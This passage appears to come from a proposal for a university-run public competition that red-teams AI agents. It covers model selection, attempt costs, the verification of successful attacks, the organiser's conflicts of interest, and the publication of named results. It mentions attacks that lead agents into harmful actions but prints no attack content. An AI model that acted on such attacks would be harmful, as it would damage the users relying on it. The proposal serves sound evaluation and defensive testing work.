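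The panel also sets a rule for choosing models, such as including each developer's most capable public model as of a fixed date, with the default customer settings. The organiser buys access as any customer would, so a company can't keep a weak model out by refusing to cooperate. Developers don't have to be among the five sponsors to be included. Unreleased models can take part separately, outside the ranking.

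HackMyClaw's model calls cost roughly 8 cents per attempt. At that rate, $20,000 pays for 250,000 attempts, and the other $4,000 pays for rerunning 1,000 successful attacks five times on each of ten models.

Software checks whether the agent took the harmful action, and judges appointed by the university hear appeals. A second team, which has no contract with any developer, checks a random 20% of the successful attacks, the same share as in Gujarat, and a smaller sample of the rejected ones. These checks can catch wrongly accepted attacks, which appeals miss. If there are 8,000 successful attacks and each check takes five minutes, checking 20% of them takes about 133 hours and costs $13,300 at $100 an hour.

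The organiser's fee is the same whichever company does well, but the university pays the last third of it only if the checks find few errors. The organiser also discloses any other income it receives from the companies in the ranking. A stricter rule banning such income would exclude Gray Swan, which has the most experience running these competitions.

The original contract requires the university to publish its report 90 days after the competition ends. The report identifies every model by its real name and gives its results for each scenario, both before and after any concealment check. Developers see the draft 30 days before publication. They can correct errors and ask the university to remove text that would help a criminal copy an attack, but they can't remove a name or a score. The report also lists what each sponsor paid and every change it requested.

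The main risk is that developers won't pay on these terms, especially if they expect to do badly. If two of the five withdrew, the fund would lose $48,000. The university could cover that by cutting the prizes to $32,000, which is less than the late 2025 competition offered, or it could ask the public funder to raise its share from $80,000 to $128,000.
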